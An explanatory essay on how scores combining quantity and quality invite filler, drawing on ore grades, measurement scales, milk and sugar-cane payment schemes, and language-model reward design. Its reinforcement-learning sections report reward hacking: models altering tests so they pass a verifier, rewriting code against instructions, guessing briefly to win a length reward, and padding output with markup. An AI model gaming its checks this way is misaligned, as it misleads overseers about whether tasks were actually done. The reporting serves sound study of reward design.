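# Does multiplying quantity by a quality score remove the incentive to add filler?

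## Filler, quantities that add up and scores that average

Many payments, rankings and rewards depend on an amount, such as tonnes of ore, hectares of woodland, words on a page or claims in an answer. Anyone rewarded by the amount can gain more by adding poor material that is easy to produce. Filler is material that someone adds because it raises the score, though it contributes little or nothing that the scorer wants. A common repair is to multiply the amount by a quality score, so that a tonne of rubbish no longer counts as much as a tonne of good ore.

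Multiplying quantity by a quality score removes only some of the incentive to add filler. Filler with zero quality adds nothing to the product, but poor material with a little quality still raises it, even though it lowers the average quality. Multiplication also creates an incentive to game the quality score, since a small unearned increase in the score raises the reward for every unit.

### Amounts, grades and averages

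Suppose a truckload of 20 tonnes of ore containing 2 percent copper is mixed with a truckload of 10 tonnes containing 0.5 percent. The first load contains 0.4 tonnes of copper and the second 0.05, so the mixture has 0.45 tonnes of copper in 30 tonnes of ore, or 1.5 percent. The total mass is the sum of the two masses, but the copper percentage is the average of the two percentages, weighted by mass.

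Mass is an extensive quantity, which the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines as a physical quantity "whose magnitude is additive for subsystems" (*extensive quantity*, 2025). The copper percentage is an intensive quantity, meaning its magnitude is "independent of the extent of the system" (IUPAC, *intensive quantity*, 2014). Half of a well-mixed heap has half the mass but the same percentage of copper.

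In *Theory of Measurement* (1974), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes set out what adding up requires. There must be a way to combine two objects, such as laying rods end to end or loading two stones into one pan, and the order and grouping must make no difference. The number for the combination then equals the sum of the numbers for its parts. Mass, length and duration meet these conditions. Density does not, and Luce and Suppes treat it as a ratio of two extensive measures, mass over volume. The copper percentage is also a ratio, of one mass to another.

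Electropedia's *extensive quantity* (2010), an entry in an online electrotechnical vocabulary, requires the parts to be disjoint. Separate loads of ore meet this condition, but separate paragraphs can repeat the same claim. Word counts still add up, whatever the words mean. The number of distinct claims in two such paragraphs, however, is less than the sum of their separate counts. A reward for "number of claims" is therefore extensive only if the counter leaves out repeats.

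Miners use the word grade for the metal content of ore. In a wider sense, grade is the quality of a unit of material on a stated scale, usually one from 0 to 1. If a stock consists of parts with quantities q₁, q₂ and so on, and grades g₁, g₂ and so on, its average quality is

average quality = (q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Each part counts in proportion to its quantity, exactly as the two truckloads did.

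Weighting by quantity stops a seller from raising the score by dividing the same ore into different loads. Suppose a buyer instead took the plain mean of the loads' percentages. The two trucks would score (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 percent. The seller could then send the good ore in four trucks of 5 tonnes and leave the poor ore in one truck of 10. The plain mean would rise to (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0.5) / 5 = 1.7 percent, although the ore would be the same. The quantity-weighted average is 1.5 percent either way. A score has partition invariance if it stays the same however anyone divides or groups the same material. Total mass and quantity-weighted average quality have this property, but the plain mean over loads does not. The trick is even easier with text than with ore, because the writer decides where one paragraph, step or claim ends and the next begins.

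### Where a scale puts its zero

The arithmetic that makes sense for a numerical grade depends on how its scale was made. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information. His classification remains the best known, though measurement theorists have disputed parts of it.

On a ratio scale, zero means "none", and the only way to change the unit is to multiply every value by a constant, as when converting pounds to grams. Copper content is on a ratio scale because 0 percent means no copper, and ore at 2 percent holds four times as much copper per tonne as ore at 0.5 percent.

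On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but zero is set by convention. Stevens's example is temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where converting from one to the other means multiplying by one constant and then adding another. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

In ratings from 1 to 5 stars, differences are at best meaningful, but ratios are not. A website could relabel the same ratings as 0 to 4 without changing the information they convey. A four-star hotel would then have three times the score of a two-star hotel instead of twice, although the difference would still be two points. Relabelling also lowers the average by one point, so comparisons between averages stay the same. But when a rating is multiplied by a quantity, the position of zero affects which filler increases the result.

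Stevens would have been stricter about many quality scores. He listed the "grade or quality of leather" among ordinal scales, which give only an order, and he held that means computed on such scales are wrong to the extent that the steps between neighbouring values differ in size. He did not want to forbid computing them, because the results are often fruitful. But averaging quality scores assumes that the step from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as the step from 0.6 to 0.8, which is a fact about the ore for copper grades but only an assumption for essay scores.

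The type of scale is separate from the distinction between extensive and intensive quantities. The copper percentage is intensive but has a true zero. Stevens avoided the words "extensive" and "intensive" in naming his scales because earlier writers had used both for interval scales.

### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law generalizes this: a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people use it as a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes several ways this happens, some of which don't require anyone to game the measure. For example, height correlates with skill at basketball, but the best few players among the tallest people are unlikely to be the very tallest, so selecting by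 height alone will probably miss them.

Filler is an example of a different mechanism, in which the incentive changes what people do. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked in class. Students then have reason to ask questions that detract from learning. Learning may fall as the number of questions rises, because the number alone never produced the learning. Manheim also notes that people choose such measures because they are easier to use. For example, it is easier to count a programmer's lines of code than to judge how well the code performs.

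He recommends what he calls pre-gaming, which means imagining how people could game a metric before anyone adopts it. For scores built from an amount and a grade, much of that exercise is arithmetic. But the arithmetic treats the grades as fixed, and Goodhart's law applies to them too, because a quality score is also a measure.

### Training a language model on a reward

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are an unusually clear example of work done for a score. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives each of the model's answers a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. A program can check the answer to some tasks, such as a sum with a known result; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as training with verifiable rewards. No such check exists for advice or essays, and *Deep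 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the behaviour people want from a language model is hard to write as a simple numerical function. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as imitating human evaluations and then serving as the environment in which the language model trains. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the updated model's answers and using them to refine the reward model.

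The way a reward model learns has a consequence for its zero. In the usual set-up, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. As with the stars, the comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so a reward of 0 from such a model does not mean "worthless".

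Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimise it too far. Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself. He lists length bias, the best-known form of filler in this field, among the method's unexpected difficulties.

A language model can add a paragraph of filler with a little computing time, whereas a student who pads an essay has to type it, and a mine that pads its ore with waste rock has to dig and haul the rock. The reward doesn't account for even that computing time unless the designer includes a length penalty. A tiny gain per unit of filler would not justify the student's or the mine's effort, but almost any gain is enough to favor padding by a model, and a training run that samples a great many answers is likely to produce padding that brings one.

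### A stock of 100 units and an offer of filler

Suppose a stock contains 100 units, such as tonnes or sentences, all of grade 0.8. Someone can add any amount of grade 0.2 filler at no cost. Grade 0 means worthless and equal steps in grade are worth the same, so the grades form a ratio scale, unlike most real quality scores.

Add 50 units of filler. Quantity rises from 100 to 150. Filler now makes up a third of the stock, and its grade lies 0.6 below that of the original material, so average quality falls by a third of 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.6. In general, adding m units of grade h to a stock of Q units with average quality g gives

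new average = g − (m / (Q + m)) × (g − h)

The fraction in the middle is the share of new material in the enlarged stock. Larger additions of the same filler give these figures:

| Filler added | Quantity | Share of filler | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 125 | 1/5 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 150 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 200 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 300 | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 9/10 | 0.26 |

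Each unit of filler adds one unit of quantity, however much has already been added, but it lowers average quality by less than the unit before it. The first 50 units lower the average by 0.2, while 50 more on top of 200 lower it by less than 0.03, and no amount of filler can push it below 0.2. Someone who has already padded a stock heavily can therefore keep padding it with little further effect on the average.

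Every row of the table includes the same 100 good units at grade 0.8. Whether 150 mixed units are better or worse than 100 good ones depends on what the owner wants them for. A smelter that pays to crush each tonne may prefer the smaller heap, and a reader with ten minutes probably prefers the shorter text. Someone who can sort the good units from the bad without effort or expense loses nothing when bad units are added.

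Whether adding filler raises a score that combines quantity and quality depends on the formula. Formulas can be compared by their break-even grade, the grade at which adding a little more material leaves the score unchanged. Adding material above that grade raises the score, so filler of grade 0.2 is worth adding to this stock under any formula whose break-even grade is below 0.2.

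## Adding a quality term to the quantity

The simplest way to make a score respond to quality is to add a second term. With Q for the quantity and g for the average quality, the score becomes

score = a × Q + b × g

where a and b are weights that the designer chooses. A marking scheme that gives an essay one point per hundred words and up to ten points for style has this form.

### When filler pays under a sum

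Adding m units of filler of grade h raises the first term by a × m. It also lowers the average quality by (m / (Q + m)) × (g − h), so the whole score changes by

change = m × (a − b × (g − h) / (Q + m))

The filler pays if the bracket is positive, which happens when the enlarged quantity Q + m exceeds b × (g − h) / a. For a very small addition, m hardly matters beside Q, and the condition becomes

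Q > b × (g − h) / a

Each unit of filler adds the same amount a to the score at any quantity, but it lowers average quality by less as the quantity grows. Solving the condition for the grade gives a break-even grade of g − a × Q / b, which falls as the quantity rises.

Take the stock of 100 units at grade 0.8, with a = 0.001 and b = 1. A thousand units then count for as much as the whole quality scale from 0 to 1. The score starts at 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.90 and the break-even grade at 0.7, so a little filler of grade 0.2 lowers the score. Larger amounts have a different effect:

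| Filler added | Quantity term | Quality term | Score | Break-even grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 145 | 0.245 | 0.445 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.90 | below 0 |
| 900 | 1.000 | 0.260 | 1.26 | below 0 |

The score is lowest at about 145 units of filler, where the break-even grade has dropped to the filler's grade of 0.2. Every unit after that raises the score, which returns to 0.90 at 500 units and then rises without limit as the quantity term keeps growing. Once the stock contains about 265 units of filler, adding even worthless material raises the score.

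Someone who adds filler a few units at a time and stops when the score drops won't pad this stock, but someone who can add 600 units at once ends up with a score of 0.99. For a producer who starts with 1,000 good units, there is no initial dip, because even the first unit of filler raises the score.

Changing the weights moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. If a is halved, the padded stock must exceed 1,200 units instead of 600 before the filler brings a net gain. A firm limit on quantity would help. If no stock could exceed 500 units, this filler would never be worth adding to this stock, but filler of grade 0.5 would still be worth adding because its threshold is only 300 units.

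The sum also gives a high score to a nearly empty stock. A single unit of grade 0.8 scores 0.801, so throwing away 99 of the 100 good units lowers the score by only 11 percent.

### Multiplying two scores instead

Both weaknesses arise because a high value of one term in a sum can make up for a low value of the other. Suppose an answer gets a mark x for correctness and a mark y for style, each between 0 and 1. A wrong answer in perfect style has a sum of 0 + 1 = 1, the same as an answer with 0.5 on both. Multiplying the marks instead gives 0 for the wrong answer and 0.25 for the other. If x is 0.01, the product can't exceed 0.01, whatever the style mark.

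Multiplication also removes the need to choose weights, because doubling one factor doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But it requires scores with a meaningful zero. A reward model's score doesn't have one, so it can safely be added to quantity but not multiplied by it.

When both marks are low, improving one of them barely raises their product. Raising x by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum whatever y is, but adds only 0.1 × y to the product. With both marks at 0.01, that large improvement in correctness raises the product from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The score therefore gives little guidance to a learner that makes small changes and checks their effect.

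This matters for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of the experiments below. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The standard version divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies small differences. But if every product in the group is exactly zero, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

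### Passing a test and resembling an example

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained language models on the product of two scores and compared this with training on the sum. The first score comes from a verifier and is 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. The second comes from a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish example answers from the language model's own. This score is the estimated probability that an answer is one of the examples, so an answer the discriminator can't distinguish from them gets about 0.5. The researchers kept retraining the discriminator as the language model changed.

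In the bug-fixing task, the language model had to repair faulty Python programs from programming contests. The verifier ran each program's tests, and the examples were repairs by human programmers, who usually change only a little code. A model trained on the verifier's score alone rewrote programs from scratch, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Training on the product raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones.

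In countdown-code, the model must combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file, and the verifier runs the test on the solution, so the model can easily pass by altering the test. The examples here came from another model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them contained this kind of cheating. Training on the product raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, and the model cheated 1 percent of the time. Models that imitated the examples and then trained on the verifier's score alone cheated more than 96 percent of the time.

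Those figures compare the product with the untrained model or with verifier-only training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from multiplying. Damani and colleagues compare the two rewards directly in a plot and report that the choice made little difference in bug fixing but a substantial difference in countdown-code.

For example, suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and altered tests 0, which are made-up but plausible values. If the reward is the sum, cheating always gets 1 + 0 = 1. An honest attempt gets 1.5 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, so a model that solves 20 percent of the problems averages 0.7 and does better by cheating. Honest attempts get a higher average reward than cheating only once the model solves over half of the problems. If the reward is the product, cheating gets 1 × 0 = 0 and honest attempts average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the model does better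 by being honest from the start.

Bug fixing had no comparable shortcut. Damani and colleagues explain that edits close to the original program are more likely to look human, so the discriminator gave the model a smooth signal towards small repairs. The model learned to make such repairs even when the reward was a sum.

The product of two scores is reliable only if both scores are. In countdown-code, cheating rose for a while around the thirtieth training step before falling to almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise altered tests only after they had become common. Until then, cheating answers scored well on both factors.

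They used the discriminator's probability, D, as its score, so the score was never negative. Another option was the log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. With that option, a repair that passed its tests with D = 0.3 would have scored about −0.85, which is lower than the 0 given to a failed repair.

### Small weights and partial credit

Giving the easier score a small weight in a sum does not always prevent such trades. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. An answer earned one point for being right and one for staying under 200 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. When trained on the plain sum, the model stopped reasoning and wrote nine-token guesses. It got at least one of four attempts right on 22 percent of problems, compared with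 63 percent for a model trained on correctness alone. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the result was 21 percent.

The small weight failed partly because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight whenever correctness doesn't vary within the group. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.1, the short ones earn 0.1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the scaled rewards are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.5 gives the same scaled rewards.

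The same cancellation affects a × Q + b × g. If the quality scorer gives every answer in a group the same mark, GRPO reinforces the longer answers as strongly with a tiny quantity weight a as with a large one. If the scorer doesn't detect padding, keeping a small therefore gives no protection against it on those prompts.

*GDPO* (2026) reports a related result for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning. The model received one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and the effect became clear only at 0.25.

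Using a plain product did not improve the result of the brevity experiment. Li and colleagues also trained on the smaller of the brevity and correctness marks, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1, and the result was again 22 percent. A long, correct answer scores 0 under this rule. Before training, only 0.3 percent of the model's answers were both short and correct, so training had very few good answers to reinforce. Lucky guesses probably made up a growing share of the reinforced answers, since a bare guess is always short and sometimes right.

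A different combination worked much better. It multiplied the brevity mark by the correctness mark but also gave credit for correctness on its own:

score = correctness × (1 + brevity) / 2

A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Designers call such a multiplier a gate because the second reward counts only when the first condition holds. The model trained on this score solved 58 percent of the problems, and its answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone.

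In *GDPO*, gating the length reward made the effect of changing its weight more predictable. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Accuracy gains were less reliable. With ordinary GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 percent on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, but lowered it slightly on three of the four other benchmarks.

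Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a similar repair to the reward for a model that answers questions by searching documents. The reward added a correctness score to a score for grounding answers in the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties, for example for repeated searches. During training, the reward rose while the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma then multiplied every term except correctness by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with correctness. The failure looks the same as in the controlled comparisons, but the evidence is weaker because it is one engineer's account of his own training runs.

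Verma also warns that a model that is almost never right will learn nothing about the gated behaviour from a gate. In that case, he recommends starting from worked examples or giving partial credit. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) partly supports giving partial credit. Dream-Coder, a model trained only on whether its programs ran correctly, scored 3.6 percent on a coding benchmark. Adding rewards for format, syntax and similar features raised its score to 11.1 percent. A second model, DiffuCoder, already scored 14.9 percent with the correctness reward alone, and adding a format reward lowered its score to 8.9 percent. Extra rewards seem to help mainly when the main reward gives too little signal.

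### A length gate for transcribed pages

A gate can also be based on quantity. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for OCRia-1, a model that turns images of document pages into text. The reward is a weighted sum of 34 components, 12 of them penalties, and a length gate multiplies seven components that score the page's content. The training pages have reference transcriptions, so the designers know roughly how long each output should be, which they rarely would for an essay or a chatbot's answer.

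The gate has one factor for outputs that are too long and another for those that are too short. Let n be the output's length in characters and n* the reference's length. The factor for long outputs depends on the ratio r = n / (n* + 167). It is 1 up to r = 1.5, then falls linearly to 0 at r = 4. The factor for short outputs depends on s = (n + 250) / n*. It is 1 when s is at least 0.6, falls linearly to 0.3 as s drops to 0.2, and stays at 0.3 for smaller s. The added constants keep short pages from losing credit over a small difference in length. A third factor removes credit in proportion to runaway repetition.

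For outputs that are too long, the reward also includes a subtracted penalty, which begins at 1.3 times the reference length on all but the shortest pages. For a reference of 4,000 characters and an output without repetition, the formulas give these values:

| Output length | Share of content credit kept | Length penalty, before weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
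| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 12,000 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 17,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

A gate multiplies the content score of a short output instead of subtracting a penalty from it. Rangapur and colleagues explain that a subtracted penalty can give an empty output a higher reward than one containing half the page. The gate avoids this. An output containing half of the 4,000-character page, with a content score of 0.4, keeps 0.93 of that score, or 0.37, while an empty output has no content score to multiply. The gate's floor of 0.3 also means that two very short outputs of different quality still get different rewards, so the model can learn from the better one.

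They had a similar problem with tables. If they had penalized only unclosed tables, omitting a table would have drawn a smaller penalty than cutting it short, so they also penalize outputs with far fewer rows than the table should have.

Before training, they tested each component on constructed answers. In one version of the reward, components returned a fixed middle score when they had nothing to compare, so an empty answer received a quarter of the summed score. They changed those components to return zero in that case. A check on reading order needed a similar correction, because an empty sequence contains nothing out of order.

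The tests for text formatting had the opposite weakness. They checked whether the output reproduced the page's bold type and other styling, but not whether it added styling that the page lacked. A model could therefore raise its score by styling every line, a form of filler made of markup. The length gate does little to prevent this because a few extra marks barely lengthen the output, so Rangapur and colleagues added a penalty for styling beyond the amount on the page.

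## Multiplying quantity by average quality

Marks for correctness and style are separate, and an answer can improve on one while the other stays put. Quantity and average quality are linked, because working out the average already involves dividing by the quantity. Multiplying by the quantity undoes that division:

Q × g = Q × (q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + …) / Q = q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + …

The product is therefore the sum of each part's quantity times its grade. For the two truckloads of ore, it is the 0.45 tonnes of copper they contain.

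Quantity times average quality equals the sum of each item's quantity times its grade. Adding an item therefore changes the total by that item's own quantity times its grade, whatever else is in the stock. Filler raises the total if its grade is above zero and leaves it unchanged if its grade is zero.

In the running example, adding 50 units of grade 0.2 filler raises the product from 100 × 0.8 = 80 to 150 × 0.6 = 90. Because the average falls, each of the 100 original units counts for 0.2 less, a loss of 20. But the 50 new units each count at the new average of 0.6, a gain of 30. The net gain of 10 is the filler's quantity times its own grade, 50 × 0.2.

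| Filler added | Average quality | Quantity × average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 120 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 160 |
| 900 | 0.26 | 260 |

Adding 400 units of filler doubles the score, as would adding another 100 good units, because four units of grade 0.2 always count as much as one unit of grade 0.8. This exchange rate is correct for copper ore if we ignore the cost of crushing the rock, but few readers would accept four paragraphs of grade 0.2 in place of one of grade 0.8.

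The identity holds only if the average is weighted by quantity. With a plain mean over lots, adding the 50 units of filler lowers the product to 75 if the good material is in one lot, but raises it to 102 if the producer splits the good material into four lots.

The identity can also fail when a reader gives the whole text a single mark. Adding the 50 units of filler then lowers the product only if the mark is below 80 / 150, or about 0.53. A reader who disliked the padding enough to give the longer text 0.5 would deter it, but one who barely noticed it would give a mark above the weighted average and so reward it.

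### What filler costs to make

So far the filler has been free. Suppose a buyer pays a price p for each point of the score, and a unit of filler of grade h costs its producer c. The unit earns p × h, so it pays when

p × h > c, or h > c / p

At a price of €1 per point, a unit of filler graded 0.2 earns 20 cents. The producer loses 10 cents on each unit if it costs 30 cents to make, and gains 15 cents if it costs 5. Filler is profitable above a grade of 0.05 if a unit costs 5 cents, and above 0.001 if it costs a tenth of a cent. A language model can produce a unit for close to nothing, so its filler is profitable unless it is almost entirely worthless.

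If the cost per unit of filler stays the same, the thousandth unit brings as much profit as the first, so the producer keeps adding filler until the material runs out or the buyer stops accepting it. Paying more per point makes this worse, because a buyer who doubles the price to attract more good material also halves the break-even grade.

Cheap filler can even displace good material. Suppose a good unit has a grade of 0.8 and costs 50 cents, a unit of filler has a grade of 0.2 and costs 5 cents, and the producer has €50 to spend. The money buys 100 good units, worth 80 points, or 1,000 units of filler, worth 200 points. Filler scores higher because it earns 4 points per euro, while good material earns 1.6. The producer would go back to good material only if filler cost more than 12.5 cents a unit.

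### A scale that starts at one

All this assumes that worthless material has grade 0. On a scale of 1 to 5 stars, the worst material gets one star, so each unit of it adds one point to quantity × average quality. The table calculates this product for the same stock under four labellings of the same grades, each evenly spaced from worthless to perfect.

| Scale | Original stock | With 50 units of grade 0.2 filler | With 50 worthless units |
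| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 0 to 4 | 320 | 360 | 320 |
| 1 to 5 | 420 | 510 | 470 |
| −2 to 2 | 120 | 60 | 20 |

Stretching the scale from 0–1 to 0–4 multiplies every score by four and changes no decisions, but moving the zero does. On the 1 to 5 scale, adding even worthless material raises the score, while on the −2 to 2 scale, adding the filler that was graded 0.2 out of 1 halves it.

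The reason is easy to see in symbols. If a scale gives a unit of grade g a mark of k + n × g, the product becomes

k × Q + n × (q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + …)

The first term adds k points per unit of quantity, regardless of quality, where k is the score given to worthless material. If k is positive, this term restores the reward for bulk that the quality score was supposed to remove.

Adding the same constant k to all of a reward model's scores gives equivalent scores, but it can change which answer wins when the scores are multiplied by length. Suppose a 100-word answer scores 3 and a 200-word answer scores 1. The products are 300 and 200, so the shorter answer wins. If k is 100, the scores become 103 and 101, the products become 10,300 and 20,200, and the longer, worse answer wins.

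### Subtracting a baseline

A designer can also move the zero on purpose. A baseline b is a fixed grade that the scorer subtracts from average quality before multiplying:

Q × (g − b) = q₁(g₁ − b) + q₂(g₂ − b) + …

Each unit now adds its grade minus the baseline b to the score, so a unit of grade b leaves the score unchanged. With a baseline of 0.3, the original stock scores 100 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 50. Adding 50 units of grade 0.2 filler reduces the score to 150 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 45, because each unit of filler subtracts 0.1.

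When material has a cost c, adding it is worthwhile only if h > b + c / p. As c approaches zero, the break-even grade falls only to b, so the baseline still deters filler that costs nothing to make.

The score also equals Q × g − b × Q, which is the plain product minus b for every unit. Subtracting a fixed penalty per sentence from the sum of the sentences' grades is therefore equivalent to subtracting a baseline from their average grade. The Clip reward for language-model reasoning also subtracts a threshold from each step's score, but it then sets any positive result to zero.

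### Milk by volume, by fat and by solids

Dairies have used these formulas for more than a century. Milk is mostly water, and creameries make butter from the fat. Adolph Schoenman taught milk testing at the University of Wisconsin when creameries commonly divided their income among farmers by the weight of their milk. In his 1894 *Instructions for Testing Milk and Dividing Money*, he wrote of the "great injustice of pooling milk by weight only".

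Suppose two farmers each deliver 100 kg of milk, one with 5 percent fat and the other with 3 percent. If they are paid by the weight of the milk, each gets half the money, although the first delivered five of the eight kilograms of fat. If the second farmer then adds 20 kg of water, his share rises to 120 / 220, or 55 percent. If they are instead paid by the weight of fat, which is the quantity of milk times its fat content, he gets three eighths with or without the water. Fat content is the quality score here, and the water is filler with a score of zero.

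Paying this way required a test that creameries could run themselves. The Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station's *The Babcock Test as a Basis for Payment in Cream-gathering Creameries*, also from 1894, gives instructions for sampling, testing and bookkeeping. But the right grade depended on the product. Another bulletin of the period, *Milk and Butter Tests*, calls butterfat a good practical measure of milk's value but adds that casein, a protein, matters more to cheese makers.

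Paying farmers for fat or protein gives them no reason to add water, but the dairy still has to haul, pump and evaporate the water naturally in the milk. Many dairies therefore use a formula called A+B−C. They pay one price per kilogram of protein (A) and another per kilogram of fat (B), and subtract a charge for every litre (C). A litre raises the farmer's pay only if its fat and protein are worth more than the charge.

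Shalloo, Dillon and Wallace (2008), in *Development of an efficient milk production profile of the Irish dairy Industry*, compared this formula with two others, using deliveries from 9,186 Irish farms. The first alternative raised or lowered the price per litre by a set amount for each 0.1 percentage point of fat or protein, with no charge for volume. The second paid a constant 7 cents per litre and made smaller adjustments for fat and protein. The researchers set all three to pay the same for average milk. The prices below are in cents per litre, and the top and bottom tenths are the suppliers whose milk had the most and least fat and protein.

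| Payment system | Average milk | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustments only | 25.77 | 27.10 | 24.51 | 2.59 |
| 7 cents per litre plus smaller adjustments | 25.77 | 26.72 | 24.87 | 1.85 |
| A+B−C, with a charge of 5.92 cents | 25.77 | 27.31 | 24.20 | 3.11 |

Paying a positive constant per litre has the same effect as using a quality scale that starts at one. It rewards volume and, if the average price is held fixed, leaves less money to reward fat and protein. Shalloo and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which ten of twelve Irish processors paid such a constant, up to 6.8 cents per litre at Lakeland Dairies. Lakeland and two others had since moved to A+B−C.

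The charge in A+B−C is usually small beside the value of the milk. Irish Farmers Journal's *Is the focus on milk solids worth it* uses prices from the dairy company Tirlán of about €7.61 per kilogram of protein and €3.80 per kilogram of fat, with a charge of 4 cents per litre. A tank of 10,000 litres with 3.8 percent protein and 5.1 percent fat earns €4,973 for its solids and loses €400 to the charge. At these prices, milk with a tenth as much protein and fat would still earn slightly more than its charge. Farmers can therefore still profit from extra litres of thin milk if they are cheap enough to produce, and the charge mainly favours rich milk over thin milk.

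Irish farmers moved towards richer milk. Between 2005 and 2025, according to the same article, the volume of Irish milk rose by 80 percent and the weight of fat and protein in it rose by 101 percent. The article credits the new formula, better breeding, research and grassland advice, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. The fat content of American milk rose faster than that of Irish milk in the decade to 2025.

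American milk rules show how easily a payment for bulk gets back into a formula. Federal regulations set minimum payments in eleven regions, seven of which pay by components (Greene, 2022, *Federal Milk Marketing Orders*). In one of these seven, under eCFR's *Payments for Milk*, farmers receive a price for each pound of butterfat, protein and other solids, plus an amount for each hundred pounds of milk called the producer price differential. The differential shares out what the region's milk earns in all its uses beyond the value of the components for cheese, so it isn't meant to discourage thin milk. It works as a baseline in months when it is negative, but Greene reports that the average across regions was below zero in only 13 of the 120 months from 2010 to 2019. In the other months, farmers were typically paid something for weight alone.

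A separate bonus for volume can have a stronger effect. Irish Farmers Journal's *Two NI milk payment models compared* points out that a Northern Ireland farmer close to a million litres a year may gain more by reaching that threshold than by producing richer milk. This is true with or without A+B−C.

Paying farmers for several milk components also sets the relative prices of those components, and farmers can favour whichever is cheapest to increase. In the United States, butterfat has grown faster than protein, and CoBank's *The US butterfat boom has become a double edged sword* describes a growing mismatch between the balance of the two and what cheese makers need. Prices can correct this if they follow demand, but fixed weights in a score would not.

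### Four points off the sugar in cane

Sugar mills in Queensland, which grows about 95 percent of Australia's cane, use a much larger baseline. The Australian Sugar Milling Council (2015), which represents the mills, gives the formula that most of them use:

cane price = 0.009 × sugar price × (CCS − 4) + 0.608

The prices are in Australian dollars per tonne, and CCS (commercial cane sugar) is the percentage of recoverable sugar in the cane. The formula subtracts 4 from the CCS, and the grower's total payment is the formula's result multiplied by the tonnes delivered. The final constant, which differs by a few cents between mills, is a small payment for each tonne regardless of its CCS. It lowers the CCS at which the mill pays nothing to slightly below 4, or about 3.85 when sugar is $450 a tonne.

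Suppose a grower delivers 100 tonnes with a CCS of 14 and lets another 10 tonnes of leaves and soil into the load. If the mill's measurement reflects the whole mixture, CCS falls to 12.7 and the payment drops by about $156, or nearly 4 percent. If the payment were simply proportional to tonnes multiplied by CCS, the waste would not have changed it.

However, MSF Sugar's *Cane Pricing Guide* explains the 4 as the miller's share of the sugar, not as a way to keep out leaves and soil. Cane once had a typical CCS of 12, and the industry wanted a third of the sugar to go to the miller and the rest to the grower, so it subtracted 4. The factor 0.009 reflects a standard recovery of 90 tonnes of sugar for every 100 tonnes of CCS.

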